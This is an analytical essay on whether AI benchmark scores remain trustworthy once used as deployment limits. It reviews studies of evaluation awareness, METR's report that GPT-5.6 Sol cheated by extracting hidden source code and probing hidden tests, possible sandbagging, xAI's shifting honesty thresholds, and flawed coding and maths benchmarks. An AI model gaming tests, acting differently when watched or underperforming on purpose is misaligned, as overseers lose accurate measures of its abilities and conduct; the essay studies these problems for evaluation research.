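A model may also behave differently if it realises it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use, and asked each model up to five questions per record, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

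The researchers then calculated how often a model gave a random test record a higher score than a random record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models got between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models did better than their predecessors.

These figures depend on the method. With a fixed set of questions instead of ones chosen for each model, the result could be up to 0.08 lower. Every judging model also rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. Which model wrote a conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores on real-use records, enough to change the ranking of the judges. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

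Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound because a model that recognises a test when asked may not notice it unprompted. Researchers can also count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models made such remarks in fewer than 5% of cases in every condition. This count is a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without writing it down. The true rate lies somewhere in the very wide range between the two measures.

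The rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training, according to Anthropic figures cited by Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues point out that such remarks are only a lower bound on how often a model recognizes a test. Some of the rise may therefore mean that the model wrote down its suspicions more often. If newer models recognize tests more often, a benchmark could become less informative even if its questions stay the same.

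It is less clear how much recognition affects behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied whether models' own values bias their answers, and repeated the experiment with an added sentence telling the model that the prompt was part of an evaluation. This greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all models. The paper infers that the models had not already been treating the prompts as a test, because if they had, the extra sentence would have changed nothing. But the sentence may have worked partly as a hint to behave well, and a model that only suspects a test doesn't get that hint.

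According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic used a more direct method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, adjusting the model's internal activity to suppress remarks about being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests. Other results point to a smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection in open models between detecting a test and acting differently, though it examined behaviour changes closely in just one model.

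Recognising a test can change a model's result, but a high recognition rate doesn't show that it has. This matters most for tests of safety behaviour, because a model that behaves well only when watched would pass. On a test of dangerous capability, a model could deliberately score below its ability. Uncertainty about whether recognition changed the result can be enough to make a test unusable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

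### How the scorer counts cheating

METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. It calls this the model's 50% time horizon. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the set has more than 100 tasks, the longest of which take a person about a day.

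The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used early submissions to work out the contents of the hidden tests. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the result in two other ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range | Result under a 40-hour limit |
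|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below the limit |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above the limit |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Above the limit |

A hypothetical rule restricting models with an estimated horizon above 40 hours would not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's normal method but would under either of the others, even though the model and its answers are the same in all three rows. The ranges make the result even less certain, since the first reaches 40 hours and the second begins at 13. If the rule required the whole range to lie below 40 hours, the model would not pass under any of the three methods.

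Counting an attempt as a success when the model copied the expected answer overstates its ability, because it hasn't solved the task. Counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, because the model might have succeeded without copying. Discarding these attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed. The best choice may also depend on the danger being tested for. Finding hidden source code is poor evidence that a model can do research, but it could be relevant evidence in a test of hacking.

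METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. More elicitation may also increase cheating, because *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found a weak tendency for models to exploit flaws in tests more often at higher reasoning effort.

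Scores can be wrong even without cheating. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a fault in widely used test software gave the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%. A model that reproduced them all would have stayed under a limit of 75%. The team worked with the developers to fix the fault and warned that some scores from before 23 August 2025 may be wrong.

### The missing comparison

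None of these experiments compares scores on the same benchmark with and without a deployment limit. In most of them, the researchers themselves changed the questions, settings or scoring, so the results show how far a score can move but not how far a developer would move it. Chatbot Arena comes closer because model developers had an interest in their scores there, but they wanted high scores, whereas a deployment limit can give developers a reason to want low ones.

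A direct experiment would give several teams the same model and the same test of dangerous capability. Half the teams, picked at random, would know that a score above 50% meant months of extra safety work. If those teams tried less hard and reported lower scores than the others, the limit would be the cause. Without such a comparison, it is unclear how often, if ever, developers under a limit would exploit the 5.5-point drop that Claude Opus 4.7 showed at low effort.

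## Developers' and legislators' records: what happened to scores written into rules

Some developers have written test scores into their own release rules and kept publishing scores afterwards. Their documents show how people act when a score has consequences for them, which the experiments could not show. One of the fuller records comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models.

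### Four versions of one company's rules

In February 2025, xAI published a draft *Risk Management Framework* for future models. Much like METR's template, the draft left each threshold as "X%" with an example value beside it. Six of the examples were for tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a safety document for a model released that summer, reported results on five of these tests, and the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported the sixth, ProtocolQA.

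| Benchmark | Example threshold | Reference score in the draft | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 22.1% (expert virologists) | 60% |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology questions) | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) | 87% |
| ProtocolQA | 50% | 79% (human experts) | 76% |
| BioLP-bench | 20% | 38.4% (average expert) | 47% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 35% (leading model of 2024) | 43% |
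| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous hacking questions) | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) | 79% |

Grok 4 exceeded all six example thresholds in the draft, but it might still have passed. xAI ran these tests with the model's safeguards removed, whereas the draft used the thresholds to judge whether safeguards were adequate. This suggests xAI meant to test models with their safeguards on, and refusals would then have lowered the scores.

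The draft also covered loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct an AI system or shut it down. Its main example of a limit was a lying rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models stay honest under pressure. It also gave example limits on how much a model values power, spreading itself and protection from being changed.

xAI (2025) published the finished framework on 20 August. It contained two numerical limits. A model could be acceptable for deployment if its dishonesty rate on MASK was below 1 in 2, and if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The questions came from an internal set that xAI had built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The six limits on dangerous capability were gone, as were those on a model's values.

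MASK was therefore the only example threshold that xAI kept, and Grok 4 met its 50% limit with a rate of 43%. xAI probably knew this score when it settled the rules, because it published the model's safety results on the same day. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, had reported a month earlier that the model was already out. But the 50% figure had been in the draft since February, so xAI did not fit it to Grok 4's final score. There was also a reasonable case for replacing the capability limits, because once a model's knowledge exceeds that of experts, the useful measure is whether its safeguards stop it from sharing that knowledge.

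On 30 December, xAI (2025) reissued the rules as a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, written to comply with California's Senate Bill 53. It kept both limits word for word. The law took effect two days later and allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published framework.

The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 has no numerical limits and does not mention MASK. It still refers to thresholds and risk tiers but gives no values for them, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" (xAI, 2026). xAI does not explain the change in the document. If a law punishes developers for breaking their own numerical limits but lets them choose whether to set any, they have a reason to leave them out. The timing is consistent with that motive but does not prove it. xAI also rewrote the document around the EU's code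 of practice for AI developers, and considering how reliable a test is can be better than strictly following a poor one.

Outsiders can no longer check a score against the rule. In July, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) described the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry as "sub-threshold" but did not give the threshold. The model scored 65.5% on the virology test, about three times the experts' score and more than four times the draft's example limit.

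### What MASK counts as a lie

*A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, written by the creators of MASK, describes the benchmark as a test of whether a model will knowingly contradict its own beliefs. The test situations include professional communication, reports of statistics and requests for disinformation. According to xAI, testers record the model's answer in a situation where lying is advantageous, ask about the same fact separately to find out what the model believes, and compare the two answers.

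The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. A model that has consistent beliefs on 800 of 1,000 questions and contradicts 430 of them has a rate of 43%. If further training left it with consistent beliefs on only 600 questions, and it contradicted the same proportion of those, the rate would fall to about 32%. The model would look more honest because it had fewer consistent beliefs. Evasive answers also lower the rate, because they don't explicitly contradict a belief.

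MASK measures behaviour, whereas most of the tests in the February draft measure capability. A dishonesty rate of zero would mean that a model did not lie in the situations tested, but it could still be an excellent liar in others. Testers try to help the model succeed on a hacking test, while on MASK they should look for the conditions that make it lie. In the framework that set the limit, xAI acknowledged that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

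### Grok's results against the limit

The results appear in the Grok 4, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.5 cards, and also in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Position against the 50% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | Below |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | Above |
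| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% | Below |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% | Above |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 49% | Below |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 46% | Below |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 7 April 2026 | 27% on a modified MASK | Below, on a different test |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 0.67% on "MASK-Rectified" | Limit no longer in the framework |

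Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, broke the limit six days after xAI published that limit. In the model card, xAI compared the result with Grok 4's but did not mention the limit. xAI suggested that the model's safety training might be partly responsible, since it teaches the model to answer any request that doesn't show a clear intent to do something prohibited.

xAI gave two reasons for thinking the risk was low. The model was weaker than Grok 4 on every dangerous capability that the company had measured. It was also meant for programming, and xAI did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant. Yet the same card acknowledges that customers could use it as a general chat model, and xAI had run most of its usual safety tests for that reason. According to GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Grok Code Fast 1* (2026), the model was available throughout GitHub's programming assistant,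 including its chat feature, until 15 May 2026.

The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI never directly acknowledged the breach. It also questions why concerns about loss of control shouldn't apply to a programming agent. That is a fair question, because a programming agent can run commands and change files, while a chatbot without tools can only write text.

xAI could have argued that its framework permitted the release. The August version allowed for cases where the expected benefits of a model outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. But its example was a hacking model released to trusted parties who would use it for defence, and xAI did not invoke the exception for Grok Code Fast 1.

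Grok 4 Fast had a smaller version of the same problem. It scored below the limit with reasoning on and well above it with reasoning off, and customers could use either mode. xAI advised those who needed truthful answers to keep reasoning on, but again did not mention the limit.

A limit like this gives a developer little reason to manipulate the score, because it can release a model at 71.9% anyway. xAI published the unfavourable result, and the limit did not stop the release.

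### Scores just under 50%

After Grok Code Fast 1, three of the next four results were between 46% and 49%. If developers were aiming at the limit, scores would cluster just below 50%, with few just above it, but these three come from only two models, and so few scores can cluster by chance.

xAI also left an easy way to lower the score unused. It tested Grok 4 Fast with an extra instruction to answer factual questions truthfully and not to mislead the user.

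| Mode | As released | With the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 47% | 21% |
| Without reasoning | 63% | 54% |

With reasoning on, an instruction a few lines long reduced the dishonesty rate by 26 percentage points. This makes the product more honest in these situations only if customers' copies of the model also include the instruction. Otherwise, the lower score is a poor guide to how the product behaves. xAI stated that the prompt it shipped did not include the instruction, and it put the higher dishonesty rates in its results table. This is some evidence against manipulation, although the mode without reasoning would have stayed over the limit with or without the instruction.

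The set-up differed between models. Grok 4 scored 43% with a prompt instructing it to be honest. xAI trained Grok 4.1 to be honest and reported that this reduced lying, yet both modes scored worse than Grok 4. The card gives no rate from before that training, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

A result of 49% is also too close to the limit to be reassuring. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of the situations that matter, the score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A model whose true rate was exactly 50% would score 49% or lower about a quarter of the time. xAI's rule had no margin for sampling error, so 49% passed just as 20% would have.

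### When the test changed

xAI took its next result from what it called "a modified version" of MASK and did not say what it had modified. Grok 4.20 scored 27%, which the card lists beside 43% for Grok 4. xAI had published that 43% in August, for what it described as the ordinary dataset. Unless Grok 4 happened to score the same on both versions, the two figures come from different tests.

Some of the improvement may be real. xAI suggests that Grok 4.20 became more honest because it follows instructions better. It also changed its answers less often when a user suggested a wrong one, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy much more closely. But it scored almost the same as Grok 4 on another test of whether it tells users what they want to hear.

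xAI introduced "MASK-Rectified" with Grok 4.5 in July 2026, and this time it explained the change. The new grading no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is clearly and knowingly playing a role. This is sensible in principle, since an actor who says false lines isn't lying. But MASK deliberately puts models in situations such as professional communication, where a model may be playing a role but honesty still matters. If a model writes a false statement as a company's spokesman, a lenient grader could count it as role-play and a strict one as a lie.

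The rate fell from 27% to 0.67%, but readers can't tell from these documents how much of the drop came from the model. The set of questions may also have changed, since 0.67% of 1,000 questions is not a whole number, though averaging over several runs could explain that too. xAI could separate the effects by regrading Grok 4.20's old answers under the new rules, or by testing Grok 4.5 on the original MASK.

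xAI did not need the new grading to meet its limit. The previous result was already far below 50%, and the June framework had removed the limit two weeks before the Grok 4.5 card came out. In that card, xAI calls the result a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The modified version in April is harder to judge, because the December framework still applied then and xAI had published no score for Grok 4.20 on the original test.

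### Whether MASK says much about loss of control

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that lead to disaster. If so, the limit would have been poor protection even without the breach and even if every score had been accurate.

xAI gave its reasons for using the test in August 2025. It regarded loss-of-control scenarios as speculative and hard to specify, so it measured traits that might make them more likely, such as deceiving people or flattering them. A model that readily deceives its users would be harder to supervise. xAI also called MASK an example of the benchmarks it might use and said that it planned to add thresholds for others, but the December version contained no new ones.

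The critics have the better argument about how weak the connection is. In many MASK situations, the instructions push the model towards lying. A model that lies for that reason is obeying, while the worry about loss of control is mainly about models that disobey. A model could also cause great harm with a computer without lying.

xAI later published results that allow a rough check. It placed three models in scenarios designed to tempt them into acting against the interests of their user or of xAI.

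| Model | MASK dishonesty rate | Acted against the user | Acted against xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | 23% | 12% |
| Grok 4.1 | 46–49% | 22% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% (modified test) | 14% | 4% |

Dishonesty rose from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1 while sabotage barely changed, and both fell with Grok 4.20. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, and the sabotage scenarios were also artificial. However, when a customer's instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 complied in 32% of cases, twice as often as Grok 4. xAI attributes this to better instruction-following, which it thinks may also have made the model more honest on MASK. Under a rule based only on the dishonesty rate, Grok 4.20 would have counted as an improvement despite its greater compliance with misuse.

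### The limit on restricted questions

The limit of 1 in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry questions relates more directly to a specific harm, but it is harder to trace across the model cards. In xAI's tests, the filter that screens questions before they reach Grok 4.1 missed 3% of restricted biology questions and almost none of the chemistry ones. When the testers added prompt injections, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry ones.

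The framework did not specify which condition counted. The 3% rate is under the limit, but the 20% rate under attack is four times the limit. The model may still refuse a question that gets past the filter, though. If it refused 90% of the biology questions that the filter missed under attack, it would answer only 2% of all the biology questions asked. The card gives no combined figure, so a reader can't tell whether the whole system met the limit under attack.

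xAI also disclosed a mistake in its broader test of harmful requests. The test was supposed to cover six languages, but earlier cards had reported results for English only. Those cards showed answer rates of practically zero. With all the languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the requests with reasoning and 5% without. xAI warned that the old and new figures were not comparable. The error had made its models look safer for about three months, but the company found and reported it while preparing a new release, which makes an ordinary mistake more likely than manipulation.

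xAI reported that Grok 4.5, with all safeguards on, correctly refused 97.9% of dangerous biology questions and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry questions. The failure rates of 2.1% and 3.3% would have met the old limit, but they come from a new set of questions.

### A threshold that calls for more tests

Magic, which develops AI models for programming, used a benchmark threshold to decide when to start serious safety testing. Its *AGI Readiness Policy* (2024) set the threshold at 50% on LiveCodeBench. If a model exceeded this at the end of training, Magic would put in place a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities and plans for safeguards before developing the model much further or releasing it publicly. The policy also let the company use private tests of programming skill as an alternative trigger.

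The threshold was only slightly above the 48.8% that METR's template lists for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so ordinary progress would soon bring a competitive programming model over it. That is acceptable for a rule meant to trigger closer inspection. But LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems so that models can't rely on leaked ones, and a score of 50% on one year's problems may represent more or less skill than 50% on the next year's. Such a rule should therefore name the version of the test.

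The policy alone can't show whether the limit made the indicator track capability less well. Answering that would require a series of Magic's scores and an independent measure of what its models could do.

### Tests that Claude Opus 4.6 outgrew

Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a benchmark can fail even when the developer reports high scores. The company's safety policy, which it rewrote later the same month, called for stronger protections once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company had ruled this out for earlier models with automated tests of research and programming, since a model that failed tasks any such researcher could do had not reached that level.

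In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic reported that the model had saturated most of these tests. Passing them did not prove that the model could replace a researcher, whose job involves much more than short tasks with clear answers, but the tests could no longer rule it out. Anthropic based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools around it.

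Saturation explains this much better than gaming does, because a developer who wanted to avoid the stronger protections would have tried to keep scores low. Anthropic also had strong commercial reasons to make the model good at programming and research, so the tests would have saturated at about the same time even if no safety policy had referred to them.

Saturation can still lead to a failure that the limit does cause, because once a test stops being useful, the decision rests on evidence that is easier to influence. The staff in the survey worked for the company whose obligations depended on their answers, and they could guess which answer would be more convenient. Nothing suggests that they answered dishonestly, but a question about what a model might do in three months leaves much more room for wishful thinking than a programming test with fixed answers.

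The group was also small, at 16 people. Even if they were a random sample of qualified staff, as many as 17% of all such staff could believe that the model could do the job, and a sample of 16 might still include none of them. The staff's opinions are also just another indicator of what the model can do, and their error is unknown.

### Training compute as a legal indicator

Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, rather than on benchmark scores. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations and California's Senate Bill 53 at 10<sup>26</sup>, though the California bill's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10<sup>26</sup>.

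Compute has real advantages over a test score. A developer can estimate it before training begins, a model can't change it by recognising a test, and nobody has to decide how much elicitation is enough. Its weakness is that developers keep learning to get more ability from the same amount. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, the compute needed for a given ability after t years is

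C<sub>t</sub> = C<sub>0</sub> / 3<sup>t</sup>

After two years, an ability that once took 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes a ninth as many, about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. That is far below California's threshold and barely above the EU's, and about a month later it drops below the EU's too. With a twofold yearly gain, the same tenfold drop would take about 3.3 years. Because the laws' thresholds stay fixed, they exempt increasingly capable models from the extra duties.

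A fixed threshold becomes too lenient over time if legislators want it to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability. If they want to cover the leading developers, it can keep working as long as those developers keep spending more on training. It may even become too broad for that purpose, because models that were exceptional when the law passed become ordinary and their developers still have to meet its requirements.

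Even among leading models, more training compute doesn't always mean more ability. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 came out about six months later and was more capable. Epoch thinks OpenAI got better returns from putting more work into the later stages of training a smaller model. OpenAI has not published the compute figures.

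These changes are background decay, since compute is expensive and developers were working to use less of it well before any law contained a threshold. A limit could add to the problem if a developer responded by stopping training just short of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or by training a small model on a large one's answers to get similar ability with less compute. A developer can also let a model work longer on each problem after release, which takes compute that the thresholds don't count. A possible sign of avoidance would be an unusual number of models just under the threshold after a law took effect, compared with the years before it.

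### Sorting the cases

In several of these records, the developer changed or ignored the limit, which leaves open whether the indicator still worked. These cases don't fit into the categories of limit-driven decoupling, background decay or true change.

| Case | Best explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 at 71.9% | The limit did not bind | xAI published the bad score and released the model |
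| Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 at 46–49% | Cannot tell | Too few scores, and no independent measure of honesty |
| Refusal results for English only | Background error | xAI disclosed it although the corrected figures were worse |
| Grok 4.20 at 27% | Possibly true change, mixed with a changed test | Some other honesty-related results improved; xAI did not explain the modification |
| Grok 4.5 at 0.67% | Mostly unknown | New grading, and no older model tested under it |
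| No numerical limits in xAI's June 2026 framework | The limit disappeared | This does not affect how well MASK measures honesty |
| Magic's 50% threshold | Cannot tell | A policy without a series of scores |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Background decay, caused by true change | A more capable model saturated the tests, against the developer's interest in low scores |
| Compute thresholds | Background decay | Efficiency was already improving before the laws |

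None of these cases clearly shows a score that stopped tracking capability because it was used to set a limit. This is only limited evidence against the effect, because the developers chose what to test, how to test it and what to publish. xAI's records show that a developer can release a model that exceeds the developer's own numerical limit, and Anthropic's show that people can still depend on a test after it can no longer rule out a capability. The records can't show how common either problem is, because most developers have not set numerical limits that anyone could check.

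The unfavourable results are the most believable, because xAI had no obvious reason to invent a dishonesty rate of 71.9% and Anthropic gained nothing by admitting that its tests had stopped working. Favourable results are harder to interpret. A developer that quietly adjusted the test prompt until a score of 52% became 49% would publish the same figure as one whose model scored 49% from the start.

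## Changing the metric: corrected tests, harder tests and independent measurement

When a metric becomes unreliable, a regulator can replace it and keep the limit. Whether that helps depends on why the old metric failed. Correcting wrong answers in a test removes one source of error, but it doesn't solve the problem of the developer deciding how hard to try. Wildlife managers have tried several replacement metrics, each of which removes a different cause of unreliability.

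### What wildlife managers measure instead

A research survey is carried out independently of the fishing fleet, which removes the industry's influence on the figure. Using random tows also removes the bias towards dense schools, but the survey requires a ship, a crew and a scientific team every year.

Surveys have errors of their own. *Quantifying annual variation in catchability for commercial and research fishing* (Francis, Hurst and Renwick, 2003) splits a survey's catchability into three parts: the share of fish in the net's path that it catches, the share swimming at the right height above the seabed, and the share of the stock inside the survey area. If these are 50%, 80% and 90%, the survey detects 36% of the stock. If only 60% of the stock is in the area the next year, it detects 24%, and the index falls by a third even though no fish have died.

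To see how often this happens, Francis and his co-authors examined 17 series of New Zealand surveys, each covering 4 to 25 species. They ranked the years for each species and looked for years in which most species ranked unusually high or low together. Many unrelated species are unlikely to boom or crash at once, so in those years the net probably caught an unusually large or small share of the fish present. This share, called catchability, was extreme for many species in about one year in six.

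Francis and colleagues also compared indices with the stock estimates from 48 sets of assessment data. Survey catchability typically varied by about 20% from year to year. A survey with a sampling error of 15% would therefore have a total error of 25%, because the squares of the two errors add. Commercial catch rates had a total error of only 15–20%, but the stock estimates were partly fitted to those same catch rates, which would make the errors look small. They also assumed that catchability does not change systematically with abundance, as it does under hyperstability. As a stock falls, a hyperstable catch rate stays wrong in the same direction, whereas random survey errors tend to cancel over several years. The random survey of northern cod misled assessors in some years, but in the Bonavista corridor its catch rates fell back sooner than the trawlers'.

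Statistical standardisation, which adjusts catch rates for differences in vessel, season and area, is much cheaper. Suppose large trawlers catch twice as much per hour as small ones, and a fleet that used to split its hours equally between them switches entirely to large trawlers. If the stock falls by 30%, the raw catch rate falls by only 7%, from 1.5 to 1.4 times a small trawler's original rate. The standardised rate falls by the full 30%. Standardisation can correct for fleet changes recorded in logbooks, but not for a skipper who has learned to follow schools, and the standardised index for northern cod still failed after about 1988.

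Some African hunting areas use age instead of trophy size to decide which lions can be hunted, typically allowing hunters to shoot only males about six years or older. Males that take over a pride often kill its cubs, so shooting a young pride male can reduce the population by more than one lion. An older male has had time to raise offspring. Age is therefore closer to what managers care about than size, which also depends on food and inheritance.

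But hunters have to judge the age before they shoot, and they have paid for the trip. If their estimates have an error of one year, a five-year-old will look at least six about 16% of the time, even to an honest hunter. The authority can examine the teeth afterwards and penalise mistakes, but an expert has to inspect every lion. A rise in the age of shot lions would show that hunters are obeying the rule, but showing that the rule protects the population would require counts of living lions, ideally in areas with and without the rule. The age records also become less informative about the population because they leave out younger males, just as records under a minimum horn size leave out smaller rams.

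### Replacing a coding test twice

AI developers have mostly tried to repair benchmarks by fixing their questions. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks, was made this way. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and kept the ones that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using it in February.

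The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether limits in the models or flaws in the tasks explained the slow progress. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of the flawed tasks had automated tests that rejected correct solutions. In one, the tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed.

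That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If models could solve none of them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, or lower if any of the 362 tasks OpenAI did not audit are also flawed. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it referred to a detail from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and each could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions. When a benchmark is used to set a limit on dangerous capability, unfair tests understate a model's ability and leaked answers overstate it, and both could substantially affect a score of 80%.

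OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, as the replacement. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, also moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, expecting what its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* calls "a clearer signal". In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that top scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, which gave a count of 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, and there could be more broken tasks among the 445 that the filter passed.

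Models scored above 70%, so they must have passed some of the 30% of tasks that were broken. One reason is that some tests accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Copying may be another reason. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

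OpenAI's recommendation had lasted less than five months. The company says such results inform its deployment decisions, so the faults mattered beyond leaderboards. But no deployment limit caused the faults. Both benchmarks take their tasks and tests from real software projects, whose programmers wrote each test to check one particular change. The tests were not written to grade every possible solution, so the replacement had the same weakness from the start.

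### An accurate test that soon ran out

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, went through a more thorough repair. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and a second review of a random sample found that about 1 in 20 needed correction. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced. Epoch AI released the new version on 12 June, with 135 of the 350 problems corrected and 12 removed (42% in total), according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

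In Tier 4, the hardest group, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. Suppose a model had solved 20 of the original 50 and failed the 12 corrected problems only because of their errors. If none of the 20 it solved were removed, its score would rise from 40% to 74% (32 out of 43) without any gain in ability. This is an extreme case, but Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the correction raised scores across the board while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. A limit set at 50% would then apply to previously exempt models whose scores rose past it.

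The corrected tier did not stay useful for long. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%. In September, less than three months after the correction, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for that model and called the tier saturated. Some of the rise since early 2026 came from the correction, but the differences between models on the corrected version suggest that much of it was real progress in mathematics. Epoch's corrections made the scores more accurate but could not stop models from reaching the top.

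### Questions that models can't have seen

Keeping questions private prevents them from leaking onto the public internet, but a model's developer may still have them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, along with 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch held back the rest, so it could check whether OpenAI's models did better on the material OpenAI had.

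| Part of the benchmark | GPT-5.4 Pro, material OpenAI had | GPT-5.4 Pro, material Epoch held back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and the Tier 4 difference was in the opposite direction from what cheating would produce, which is mildly reassuring. But Epoch held back the solutions to only 53 problems in Tiers 1–3, so an unfair advantage there would have to reach about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance.

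Private questions also reach the developer whenever a tester runs them on the developer's servers. According to the notes in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch ran a DeepSeek model on another company's servers for data security. Testers can do this only if the developer lets others run the model. Secrecy may also have helped FrontierMath's errors persist, since few outsiders could see the problems and report mistakes.

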